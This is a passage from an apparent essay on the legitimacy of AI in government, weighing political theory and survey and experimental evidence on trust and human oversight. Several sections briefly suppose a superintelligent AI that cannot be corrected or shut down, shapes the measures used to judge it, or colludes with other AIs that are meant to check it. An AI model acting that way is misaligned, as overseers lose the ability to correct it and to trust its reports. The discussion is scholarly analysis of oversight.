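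Caplan has a point. He doubts that majorities decide well, and he is presumably a reasonable citizen, so if other people's doubts count against economists, his should count against majority rule. Estlund's defenders can reply that some procedure has to settle disagreements, and that people can at least accept majority rule without accepting that a particular group knows best. That makes majority rule easier to accept than rule by experts, but still not acceptable to everyone.

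### Guardians

Plato wanted wise and selfless experts, whom he called guardians, to rule. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) points out that a belief in human equality is not enough to reject rule by guardians, since they could give everyone's interests equal weight. Their supporters have to show that the guardians know best what is good for the public and how to achieve it, and that they are devoted enough to the public to be trusted with power.

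Dahl doubts that any group has the knowledge needed to rule. Preserving a wilderness may put miners and timber workers out of work, and evidence cannot settle how many jobs the wilderness is worth. Even when people agree on a goal, such as helping the poor, they are usually uncertain about the means. He also thinks the comparison between rulers and doctors fails. A patient who relies on a doctor's diagnosis still decides whether to have the treatment, whereas a government can enforce its decisions with prison.

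Dahl expects even wise guardians to become despots within a few years or generations, favouring their relatives, silencing critics and taking wealth from their subjects.

AI weakens part of this case. Rost notes that a superintelligent system might have the knowledge Dahl thought no human group could have. It would also have no relatives to favour. But better forecasts would not settle how many jobs a wilderness is worth. An AI could settle that only if moral questions have answers it could discover, and if people had reason to believe it.

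Dahl also asks who would choose the first guardians, whether they would pick their own successors, and how anyone would get rid of bad ones. The company that trained an AI would make many of the first choices. If the AI helped design its replacement, it would in effect be choosing its successor.

Dahl also argues that governments neglect people who have no vote. He considers the historical evidence for this overwhelming, and cites John Stuart Mill's complaint in 1861 that nobody in government spoke up for the working classes. Developers could help by instructing an AI to consider everybody's interests, but this would not replace the vote as a way for people to object when the AI had misunderstood their interests.

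### Reasons that citizens could accept

The philosopher John Rawls would ask how an AI justifies its decisions to the people who must obey them. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) argues that officials may use political power only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would give are sufficient. They must also reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons, as free and equal people who are not being manipulated or pressured.

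A clear explanation of a policy does not necessarily give citizens a reason to accept it. In Rawls's example, Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but he had no reason to accept it. An AI could likewise explain in simple words why a religious minority should lose its right to worship. If its reasoning were too complex for anyone to follow, citizens could not judge whether the reasons were acceptable. A language model's sincerity is also difficult to establish.

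Rawls applies this standard to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, which include the right to vote but hardly port fees. He also did not think American democracy was working well. He says that sensible Social Security reforms, such as gradually raising the retirement age, had no chance of passing, and he blames the constant search for campaign money. Supporters of AI government could use the same example, but Rawls wanted public financing of elections instead.

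### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*. In an interview in Prospect's *Just freedom*, he says that free people do not live under someone else's power, even if that person treats them kindly. A horse whose rider lets it wander is still not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time.

One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when the people affected have no control over it. Citizens who can effectively contest a tax therefore remain free when they pay it, but a ruler they cannot contest dominates them even if he never uses his power.

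Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligent AI could leave people unfree even if it cared about them. It might interfere only in their interests, but so might a benevolent dictator. Sparrow thinks it would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they want, because citizens must also be able to stop a government that ignores them, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Even if its makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, it would still have the power to, so Sparrow thinks people would be free only if it could not act against their interests at all. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what people's interests are.

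Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would count against a perfectly good God, who would also have power over people that they could not control or remove. People must therefore either reject one of the premises of Sparrow's argument or hope that God does not exist. Luck also found a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends.

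Although this reply will not persuade readers who are content to hope that there is no God, it shows that many people do not value non-domination above everything else. They might accept a loss of freedom in Pettit's sense under a good enough ruler if they could be sure the ruler was good, but they cannot yet be sure of that with an AI.

Sparrow objects to the AI's power, whether or not a government has given it a post. Refusing it a post would not remove that power, and he concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. But an AI that sets port fees does not dominate parliament if parliament can switch it off, and shipowners keep their freedom as long as they can contest the fees through the courts or their representatives.

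### Why a board can fail the same tests

A small board could prevent an AI from dominating the public but then dominate the public itself. Suppose a government appoints five people because they understand AI better than anyone else. Estlund's question applies to them as it does to economists. Dahl would ask who chooses their successors. If they cannot follow the AI's reasoning, they cannot explain it to citizens as Rawls requires, and can only report that the system has usually been right.

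Formal checks on the board may not be enough to satisfy Pettit. Rost cites the European Commission as an unelected body with wide regulatory power. National governments, the European Parliament and the courts can restrain it, and they have the staff to judge what it does. Even so, the political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix argue that the European Union has a democratic deficit because there is too little real political contest over its policies. A five-person board overseeing an AI that few outsiders understood would probably be harder to contest.

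But a board could be legitimate. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund stresses that he thinks there can be legitimate bosses. Parliament could appoint and dismiss the board's members, and courts could review what they do. The board's legitimacy also depends on its powers. If it can only block the AI's decisions, the law parliament last made stays in force, but if it can also set the AI's goals, it governs the country through the AI.

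### Authority that helps people do what they should

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the most direct answer to Estlund's question. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Under his *service conception*, an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself.

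For example, every fishing crew has reason not to wipe out the cod. Suppose a crew that relies on its own judgement catches a sustainable amount in 60% of seasons, while a crew that follows an AI's quota does so in 90%. The AI then has a claim to the crew's obedience, even if nobody on board can follow its calculations. A crew that would manage 95% on its own has no such reason to obey. Raz also excludes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, so an AI would have no authority over whom people marry, even if its matches turned out to be happy.

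Critics think Raz's service conception makes authority too easy to acquire. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter reports Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz does not separate authority clearly enough from expertise. Peter herself points out that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. The service conception suits the fishing quota well because the crews share an aim, but it is less suited to pensions, where young and old citizens have conflicting reasons.

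Rost considers the service conception the most promising way for an AI to gain legitimacy. Under this conception, people need to judge only the system's record, not its reasoning. But a very capable AI would change the conditions under which people judged it and could shape the measures they used. If the same AI set the quota and estimated the number of cod, the crews could not tell whether the 90% was real.

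### The defence from results

A simpler defence is that governments exist to produce good results. If an AI's vaccine policy would save 100,000 more lives than parliament's, it is hard to explain to the families of the dead that the better policy was illegitimate. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI governance. Its weakness is that someone must check the results by an independent standard. If only the AI can tell whether the chosen measures reflect what people value, it is in effect judging its own performance.

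Judging governments by their results does not always favour experts. The political scientist Samuel Bagg finds the critics of voters' competence more convincing than its defenders, but thinks democracy can be justified by its results anyway. For instance, elections may be worth having because they remove bad rulers, even if voters are poor judges of policy. Hélène Landemore, whom Rost cites, goes further, arguing that varied groups of people who deliberate together do better than individual experts. Rost doubts that this applies to an AI whose abilities are unlike those of any human group.

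Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is the best-known recent case for *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. By Rost's account, Brennan argues that voters have proved incompetent and that this justifies restricting political participation. Rost regards a superintelligent ruler as the logical extreme of that argument.

Restricting the vote to people who know enough could still leave millions of voters to disagree with each other and remove a government. A rule that whoever knows most should decide would go further, because it would hand decisions to a sufficiently capable AI and exclude even the knowledgeable voters. If voters are as incompetent as Brennan claims, appointing an AI democratically is also a problem, because those voters would choose the politicians who chose the AI.

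### Rost's six tests

Rost combines most of these arguments into a set of tests and applies them to what he calls *bounded superintelligent authority*. His definition has five conditions:

- An AI far more capable than any person or human institution, across many areas of government, has a defined role.
- The constitution limits it to a particular field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty.
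- National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
- People can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it under rules in the constitution.
- Its authority ends unless people renew it at regular intervals.

Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds do not depend on misalignment. He requires the AI to pass all six tests, and first applies each test to an existing institution.

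| Test | What it requires | Comparison case | Result for a superintelligent AI | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for its right to decide | A risk-scoring tool in criminal sentencing | Citizens cannot assess reasons they cannot follow | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to a forum, and consequences | Central banks | All three weaken together | Depends on technical progress |
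| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Nobody has shown how to secure this | Depends on technical progress, disputed |
| Non-domination | People can contest and restrain it | European Commission | Its capability puts it beyond their control | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' check on EU laws | Limits on its tasks wear away | Structural, better design may help |
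| Resilience | Government keeps working if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |

Existing institutions get mixed results. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, when choosing a sentence. The court required warnings about the tool's limits and did not allow it to determine the sentence. Later research found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

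National parliaments in the European Union can object that a draft law deals with something countries should settle themselves. If parliaments holding a third of the votes object within eight weeks, the Commission must review the draft but may keep it. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal but said it did so for lack of support among governments. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added layers of supervision but gave the new Financial Stability Board no enforcement power.

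Rost finds that the superintelligent AI fails four tests structurally, meaning it would fail them however people built it. It fails subsidiarity because parliaments would keep finding tasks that the AI did better, though Rost thinks firm legal limits and independent review might contain this. The failures on legitimacy and non-domination are harder to address, because existing theories of both assume that people can roughly follow and challenge whoever governs them.

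### Reasoning that is hidden and reasoning nobody could follow

Whether an AI's authority is legitimate depends on why people cannot assess its reasons. COMPAS was hard to assess because its maker claimed trade-secret protection. Other systems are *opaque* because researchers lack the tools to read them, and better tools may fix that. Reasoning is *incomprehensible* if people could not follow it even with full access. By contrast, a patient reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because the judge thinks in the same way as the reader.

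Rost treats incomprehensible reasoning as normal for a superintelligence because, he argues, its advantage comes from operations human minds cannot perform, and it would lose that advantage if it had to reason as people do. That is plausible for some tasks, but an AI could also be far more capable because it reads faster and forgets nothing. It might compare 40,000 harbour records in a minute, with each step simple enough for a clerk to check. People could also assess the values behind a decision without being able to reproduce the forecast. They might accept or reject a rule that puts patients' lives before hospital costs, regardless of which model predicted the number of deaths. Rost acknowledges that if the problem turns out to be opacity, legitimacy no longer needs a new theory and his assessment changes substantially.

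### Checks that fail together

With central banks, one strong check can make up for a weak one. Rost's most original claim is that under a superintelligence, these checks would no longer be independent of one another. Understanding its reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all require people to be able to evaluate it, so if they lost that ability, they would lose all three checks.

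Checks that rely on the same experts can be much less effective together than independent ones. Suppose each of three checks misses a serious fault one time in five. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they all rely on the same experts, and those experts lack the knowledge to spot the fault one time in five, all three miss it in 20% of cases.

Dismissal is a partial exception, since people can vote a government out without understanding its policies, and parliament could end an AI's mandate in the same way. But legislators who could not tell good systems from bad ones would dismiss both about as readily.

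### Whether the tests guarantee the verdict

Rost drew his tests from democratic and republican theory, which assumes that people can understand and contest those who govern them. He then applied the tests to an AI he had defined as far beyond human ability, so it seems the AI could never have passed.

He answers first that the tests do not fail everything, since central banks largely pass on accountability while the sentencing tool partly fails on legitimacy. Second, he proposes asking, for each failure, whether the AI or the theory behind the test is at fault. He thinks the failure on public reason reveals an assumption that political theorists had never needed to state.

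The first answer is only partly convincing. Human institutions' mixed results show that the tests can distinguish between those institutions, but not that any superintelligent AI could pass. The verdict on non-domination follows almost directly from the definition, because Rost treats the capability gap itself as the source of domination. The results on subsidiarity and resilience are less predetermined, because they rest on claims about how parliaments behave and on the choice to rely on one system, both of which could turn out differently.

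Passing all six tests is also a very strict requirement. Rost admits that existing unelected bodies do not fully meet it, yet few people would abolish the European Commission for that reason. A more useful test would be whether an AI would do worse than the institution it replaced.

### Several AIs that check each other

Rost assumes a single AI for simplicity. He suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals that check one another could reduce some of the problems, and that any workable proposal would probably need them. They would help most with resilience, because if one system failed, the others could keep working unless they had the same fault.

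It is less clear that AI systems that check each other would make people free in Pettit's sense. If one AI reliably prevents another from harming people, their safety depends on the first AI, which they cannot restrain either. People would need the deciding power themselves, perhaps through a rule that sends every disagreement between the systems to parliament. But parliament would then hear only about disagreements. When the systems agreed, it could not easily tell whether they were right, had made the same mistake or had colluded.

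## Whether people trust AI decision-makers, and what the trust rests on

Estlund, Rawls and Pettit describe conditions under which people would have good reason to accept a ruler, but this doesn't settle whether people would in fact accept an AI in that role. In surveys and experiments, most people want AI to advise and humans to decide. It is harder to establish why they want this, but their reasons matter because a government might win people's trust without making its AI any more reliable.

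### Four things that people call trust

Trust is an attitude, such as a shipowner's good opinion of the AI that sets port fees. Reliance is a behaviour, and she relies on the AI if she pays its fees without having her own staff check them. The AI has *perceived legitimacy* for her if she believes it has a right to set the fees. Her trust is calibrated if it would fall when the AI started making more mistakes.

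Trust in an AI, reliance on it and belief in its right to govern can each exist without the others. An overworked official may rely on a system she distrusts because she has no time to check it. A citizen may think that an AI would govern better than his government does and still deny that it has any right to. A survey of attitudes is therefore weak evidence of what people would do or whom they would obey. Researchers also can't tell from it whether people's trust is calibrated unless they know how reliable the system is.

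Even behaviour can mislead, because people can accept an AI's advice at the same rate whether or not they can tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI gives an official 100 recommendations, 90 of them good, and she accepts 90. If she rejects exactly the ten bad ones, her reliance is perfectly calibrated. If she rejects ten at random, she will on average accept nine bad ones and reject nine good ones.

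Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use these terms interchangeably. The word "trust" appears more than 100 times in the average paper, though only about a tenth of the papers focus on it. It can mean trust in a system's reliability, in its developers or in the institution that uses it. The review also found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies. Researchers have mostly asked people about systems like today's, so the answers may not apply to an AI far more capable than its overseers.

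### Politicians, AI or both

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) provides the most direct test of the arrangements in dispute. In April 2019, the researchers had 572 people each read one of three short texts about the European Union's annual budget. In the first, EU politicians decided alone, as they do now. In the second, an AI system decided alone. In the third, the AI suggested decisions and the politicians passed them. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so the groups differed only in who had made the decision. The researchers made clear that the two AI versions were hypothetical.

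The participants then rated the process on five-point scales. *Input legitimacy* covered whether citizens had a say, and *throughput legitimacy* covered whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. *Output legitimacy* covered whether the EU would reach its goals, such as better transport links, and whether participants accepted the decision. In the table, the first three rows show differences from politicians deciding alone, and the last row shows average ratings.

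| What people rated | Politicians alone | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say | 0 | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the process | 0 | No significant difference | −0.35 |
| Acceptance of the decision | 0 | No significant difference | −0.35 |
| Reaching the goals (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.29 | 3.15 |

Starke and Lünich expected people to rate the AI above the politicians on reaching the goals, but people rated it lower. They conclude that people consider AI alone unable to achieve the goals. That overstates the result, because the AI's score of 3.15 out of 5 is slightly above the middle of the scale. The politicians also had a low score, only 1.90 for giving citizens a say.

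The participants were unpaid volunteers from a German research panel, and 59% had a higher education, so they do not represent Germany or the EU. Some may also have misunderstood the scenario, since those who read that the AI decided alone still rated the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5. A clearer description might have produced a larger gap.

The combined arrangement, in which an AI proposed the budget and humans approved it, is the most relevant to a board. People rated it no less fair than politicians deciding alone and accepted its budget just as readily. The budget was identical in each arrangement, so human approval made it more acceptable without improving it.

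### The quarter of Europeans who would let an AI decide

For *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), the Center for the Governance of Change, a research centre at IE University in Spain, surveyed 2,576 adults online in January 2019 in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country".

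Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands, with 31% in both Germany and the United Kingdom. The eight national figures average about 29%, with or without weighting by population. The lower headline figure might include people who did not answer, but the centre does not explain the difference. It claims a margin of error of 3% for about 300 responses per country, but a random sample of that size would have a margin of nearly 6 points. The Dutch result still stands out, but the order of most other countries could be due to chance.

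The question did not mention politicians. IE University added them in the headline of its press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. A respondent who wanted an AI to set electricity tariffs under a minister's supervision could have answered yes. The question also did not specify who would build the AI, what it would decide or whether anyone could overrule it, and the positions in this debate differ on those points.

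Few voters have supported such ideas when they had the chance. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) describes a campaign for an "AI mayor" in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people. It won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. One local campaign is weak evidence, because voters may have disliked the candidacy for reasons unrelated to AI. But it shows why favourable survey answers are a poor guide to how people will vote.

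### A quarter of the decision

A later finding looks more favourable to AI. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies with people in the United Kingdom. According to Gudiño and colleagues, it found that more than 60% of participants would approve of giving politicians 75% of the weight in a decision and AI 25%.

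People can approve of giving an AI a quarter share in a decision without wanting it to decide. In Dixon's model, an AI with that weight moves the port fee only a quarter of the way towards its recommendation. An AI with one vote in four could be outvoted, like SKAI in Kazakhstan.

Haesevoets and colleagues emphasise that people wanted AI to have much less weight than politicians, citizens or experts. People preferred AI to provide input and advice, and considered it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. They also thought that AI, like human experts, contributed to legitimacy more by producing good results than by making the process fair or giving citizens a say. These public views resemble Tucker's rule that unelected bodies should avoid big choices about values.

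Other surveys had similar results. In the 2024 edition of the IE University survey, reported in India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*, 79% of Europeans supported AI for public tasks such as managing traffic but opposed its use in decisions such as parole. A third of those aged 18 to 34 said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf. Young Danes seem less enthusiastic. The Digital Democracy Centre's *Hvordan stiller danskerne sig til kunstig intelligens*, based on a representative survey of 1,300 people, found no clear difference between generations in support for AI in the public sector. The Danes accepted AI as a support tool but did not want it to make final decisions.

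Surveys often blur the distinction between advising and deciding. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey that asked how much control people should keep over particular decisions, such as a medical diagnosis. One answer was that the AI decides and a human always checks, and another was that a human decides with the AI's advice. The researchers count both as human-AI collaboration. In government, that category would cover both an AI that only advises and an AI that governs with a board reviewing its decisions, so someone who wants "collaboration" might support either. Acceptance of AI fell between the two waves, so familiarity with chatbots has apparently not made people more willing to let AI decide. But two waves alone cannot show that chatbots caused the fall.

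### Confidence in AI or discontent with government

The Center for the Governance of Change thought the 25% support for AI in its 2019 survey "probably relates" to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. If so, that support might disappear once voters had better politicians, and we could infer little about the AI from it. But the centre did not show that the people who distrusted politicians were the ones who favoured AI.

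Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI* describes a survey of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. It asked whether AI should help members of parliament make better decisions, and whether "AI or robots" should make decisions instead of them. In Britain, 80% opposed having AI or robots decide instead. The Japanese were slightly more open to it but still wary. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to accept AI. This suggests that discontent is not the main reason for wanting AI, since distrust should then have raised support.

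The 80% does not necessarily mean that support has fallen since the 2019 survey, in which 31% of Britons favoured letting an AI make important decisions. The later question asked about replacing members of parliament entirely and mentioned robots, which may have put people off.

Trust in government could increase support for AI because people expect a government they trust to choose the system well and supervise it. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* reports interviews with 20 people in Norway who had seen a prototype of a welfare service that used AI. They were generally positive, partly because they had high trust in the government and partly because humans remained involved. Biały and colleagues found that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in AI systems. Positive answers about a government's AI may therefore reflect trust in the government rather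 than in the AI.

Some people may support AI in government because they think experts should govern. According to *Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI* (2023), earlier research found more such support among citizens with a technocratic idea of democracy, and less among those with a liberal-democratic one. Someone with technocratic views could favour AI without being unusually angry at politicians or impressed by any particular system.

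Distrust of politicians also doesn't seem to make people want companies to supervise AI instead. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between hypothetical ways to regulate AI in December 2025. People chose proposals that gave authority to governments about three percentage points more often than proposals that let companies regulate themselves. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The study did not ask whether AI should govern, but the small overall preference suggests that many people still think government should oversee AI.

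Some people resist AI decision-makers for reasons other than reliability. In the Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90% of respondents preferred a human boss to a flawless AI. Because the question ruled out mistakes, better test results would not have changed their minds. They may have wanted someone they could argue with, or someone who knows what it is like to have a sick child. This result fits Estlund's view that being right does not give anyone authority over others, although the question was about employers, not governments.

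### Why people reject algorithms, and why they follow them

In surveys, people respond to an imagined AI, but psychologists have also observed what people do with an algorithm's advice when their own money depends on the result.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on forecasting. In one task, participants used application data to predict how well students would do on a business degree. They first saw how a statistical model performed, how a person performed, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

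Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their experiments, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received another estimate and could revise their guess. Everyone received the same estimate, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other people. The researchers measured reliance as

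*(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)*,

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The average was about 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Someone who first guessed 70 kg and was then told 80 would move to 74.5 kg on an algorithm's advice and to 73 kg on other people's.

The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's became averse after they had. People might therefore trust a government's AI more than its officials at first, but lose that trust faster after a public failure. Logg and her colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did,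 which made their forecasts less accurate. Ministers and senior officials may well resemble those professionals.

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann, 2019) found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. That would explain why the British participants preferred AI for less ideological decisions. It also limits how far the forecasting experiments apply to policy, because a forecast turns out right or wrong, while there may be no agreed answer to how a city should divide its budget between parks and roads.

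A common fear is that officials will follow algorithms blindly, which researchers call *automation bias*. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) tested for this and for *selective adherence*, the habit of following advice when it fits a stereotype. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants, people did not follow an algorithm more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. One experiment with ordinary citizens found selective adherence, but equally for both kinds of advice. The civil servants did not show it, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits had made them more careful. People can also rely too much on human experts, so the comparison does not show that they relied on the algorithm only as much as its accuracy warranted.

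### Whether a board could raise trust without raising reliability

Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, even within limits. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), participants forecast high-school students' percentile scores on a standardised test. They learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and chose whether to use the model or their own judgement. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose it. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or change 10 of the 20 forecasts, about three quarters chose it.

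In another experiment, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. The model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so an adjustment of 2 could not make much difference to accuracy. People apparently wanted some control but did not care much how effective it was. Those who had some control were also more satisfied with the process and more inclined to think the model forecast better than they did.

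In these experiments, people benefited from trusting the model more because it was more accurate than most of them. A board with the power to make small adjustments could likewise persuade ministries to use a good AI they would otherwise ignore. Suppose officials alone get 70% of decisions right, and the board's power leads them to use the AI for 75% of decisions instead of 32%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises from about 76% to 85%. If the AI is right only half the time, the share falls from about 64% to 55%. The board increases reliance equally in both cases, so it improves decisions only if the AI is more accurate than the officials.

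Dietvorst's participants could make adjustments themselves, whereas most citizens would only know that a board could. Starke and Lünich's experiment is better evidence about people in that position. Politicians' approval removed the AI's disadvantage on fairness and acceptance, although participants were not told whether the politicians had checked the budget or were able to. The approval may have reassured participants even though they had no evidence of a real check.

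A human board could probably raise public trust in an AI without making its decisions more reliable. Public confidence is therefore no evidence that the board's review improves decisions, which has to be established separately. For trust to match the AI's reliability, a government would have to publish the AI's error rate and what the board had caught or missed, and accept that some of this information would make people trust the system less.

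### People who lose a vote

Any decision-maker will sometimes decide against some people's wishes. Political scientists call those people's willingness to accept the result as fair *losers' consent*. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase losers' consent, running an experiment with 181 paid American participants recruited online.

Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and giving domestic applicants priority over foreign ones. About half had first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and beliefs. Independently of this, about half saw a display that placed people who had given interviews on a line from opposition to support, based on the AI's predictions from those interviews. These participants had to open three profiles with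 different views, where they could listen to recordings of people explaining their experiences. Everyone then learned that the majority had voted against their preference.

The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Its effect on people's willingness to abide by the decision was smaller (0.34) and statistically less certain. People's views on the policies did not change, so the rise in trust did not come from greater agreement with the result.

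The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on their trust. It also reduced the display's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested and reacted worse to losing. A government that lets an AI consult every citizen and then overrules many of them might run into the same problem.

The researchers decided in advance that everyone would lose, so the results were not real votes. For the display, they selected profiles whose average support matched that outcome. This was a reasonable way to compare people who had all lost, but it means that the display raised trust in a majority the researchers had arranged. One participant suspected that the percentages were fake until they heard a recording of their own voice, which seemed to prove that the profiles were genuine. They were genuine,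 but the researchers had selected them to fit the result. An AI governing body could similarly show citizens sincere, moving stories selected to support whatever it had decided.

The experiment also did not test how people would react to an AI that decides alone. The AI conducted interviews, predicted opinions and chose excerpts, while the decision appeared as a majority vote among people. No group learned that an AI had made the decision, and nobody's wages or job depended on it. One participant who saw the display accepted losing because "the decision was what the majority wanted", a reason the losers would not have if an AI decided without a vote.

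## Whether a human board can judge an AI more capable than itself

In Starke and Lünich's experiment, participants found an AI's budget more acceptable when humans approved it, even without evidence that the approvers had really checked it. Many laws let government agencies use algorithms as long as a person reviews the results, on the assumption that the reviewer will catch the errors. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, guidelines and other documents and concluded that people mostly cannot do the reviewing the documents call for.

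### Rules that count on a human reviewer

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. An agency can avoid such a rule by having an official sign every decision. Fourteen others stress that officials may override the algorithm, but they often do so badly. London police officers using live facial recognition believed about three times as many matches as were correct. American judges, by contrast, often detain defendants whom a risk score would release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The remaining seven documents ask for "meaningful" oversight, which usually includes understanding how the algorithm works, but explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

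Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not be enough, because they make both kinds of mistake. Green thinks the task itself is at fault. Agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to say when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and training has reduced it but not eliminated it.

Green's second criticism is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective faced discipline, but the people who had chosen the system did not. The public could summon a board to answer for an AI's decisions, but the Detroit case suggests that its members may be the wrong people to question. A minister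 who had bought a poor system, for example, could blame the board that approved its decisions.

Green would ban agencies from using algorithms for some purposes. For other uses, an agency would have to show in a written report, before adopting an algorithm, that the decision suits one, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it. The agency would test the oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. An elected body or the public would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after a public meeting and a council vote.

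Green's criticism applies only to people who review an algorithm's individual decisions as it makes them, as a board would if it had to approve every port fee. A board that decided whether to use the AI at all, and demanded evidence that it worked, would be closer to what he recommends. But Green also wants people to make the decisions that require a lot of discretion, with help from an algorithm only where research shows a benefit. Most policy decisions require that much discretion, so his standard would rule out most AI governing bodies.

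### Screeners who overruled a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that rated each case from 1 to 20, and for a time it miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructed the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

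Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. They also seem to have picked the right families, since after investigating, the county offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low and in 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful with false alarms. They had to investigate the cases with the highest scores unless a supervisor agreed to drop them. They investigated 66% of the cases with this flag, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Some of these may have deserved an investigation for other reasons, but the workers did not spot most of the errors.

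De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. The workers still had information the fault had not corrupted, because they could open the original records and knew what the caller had said, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. A board that learns about the ports from the AI that sets the fees would not have that separate information, and a generation later its members might not have the earlier training either.

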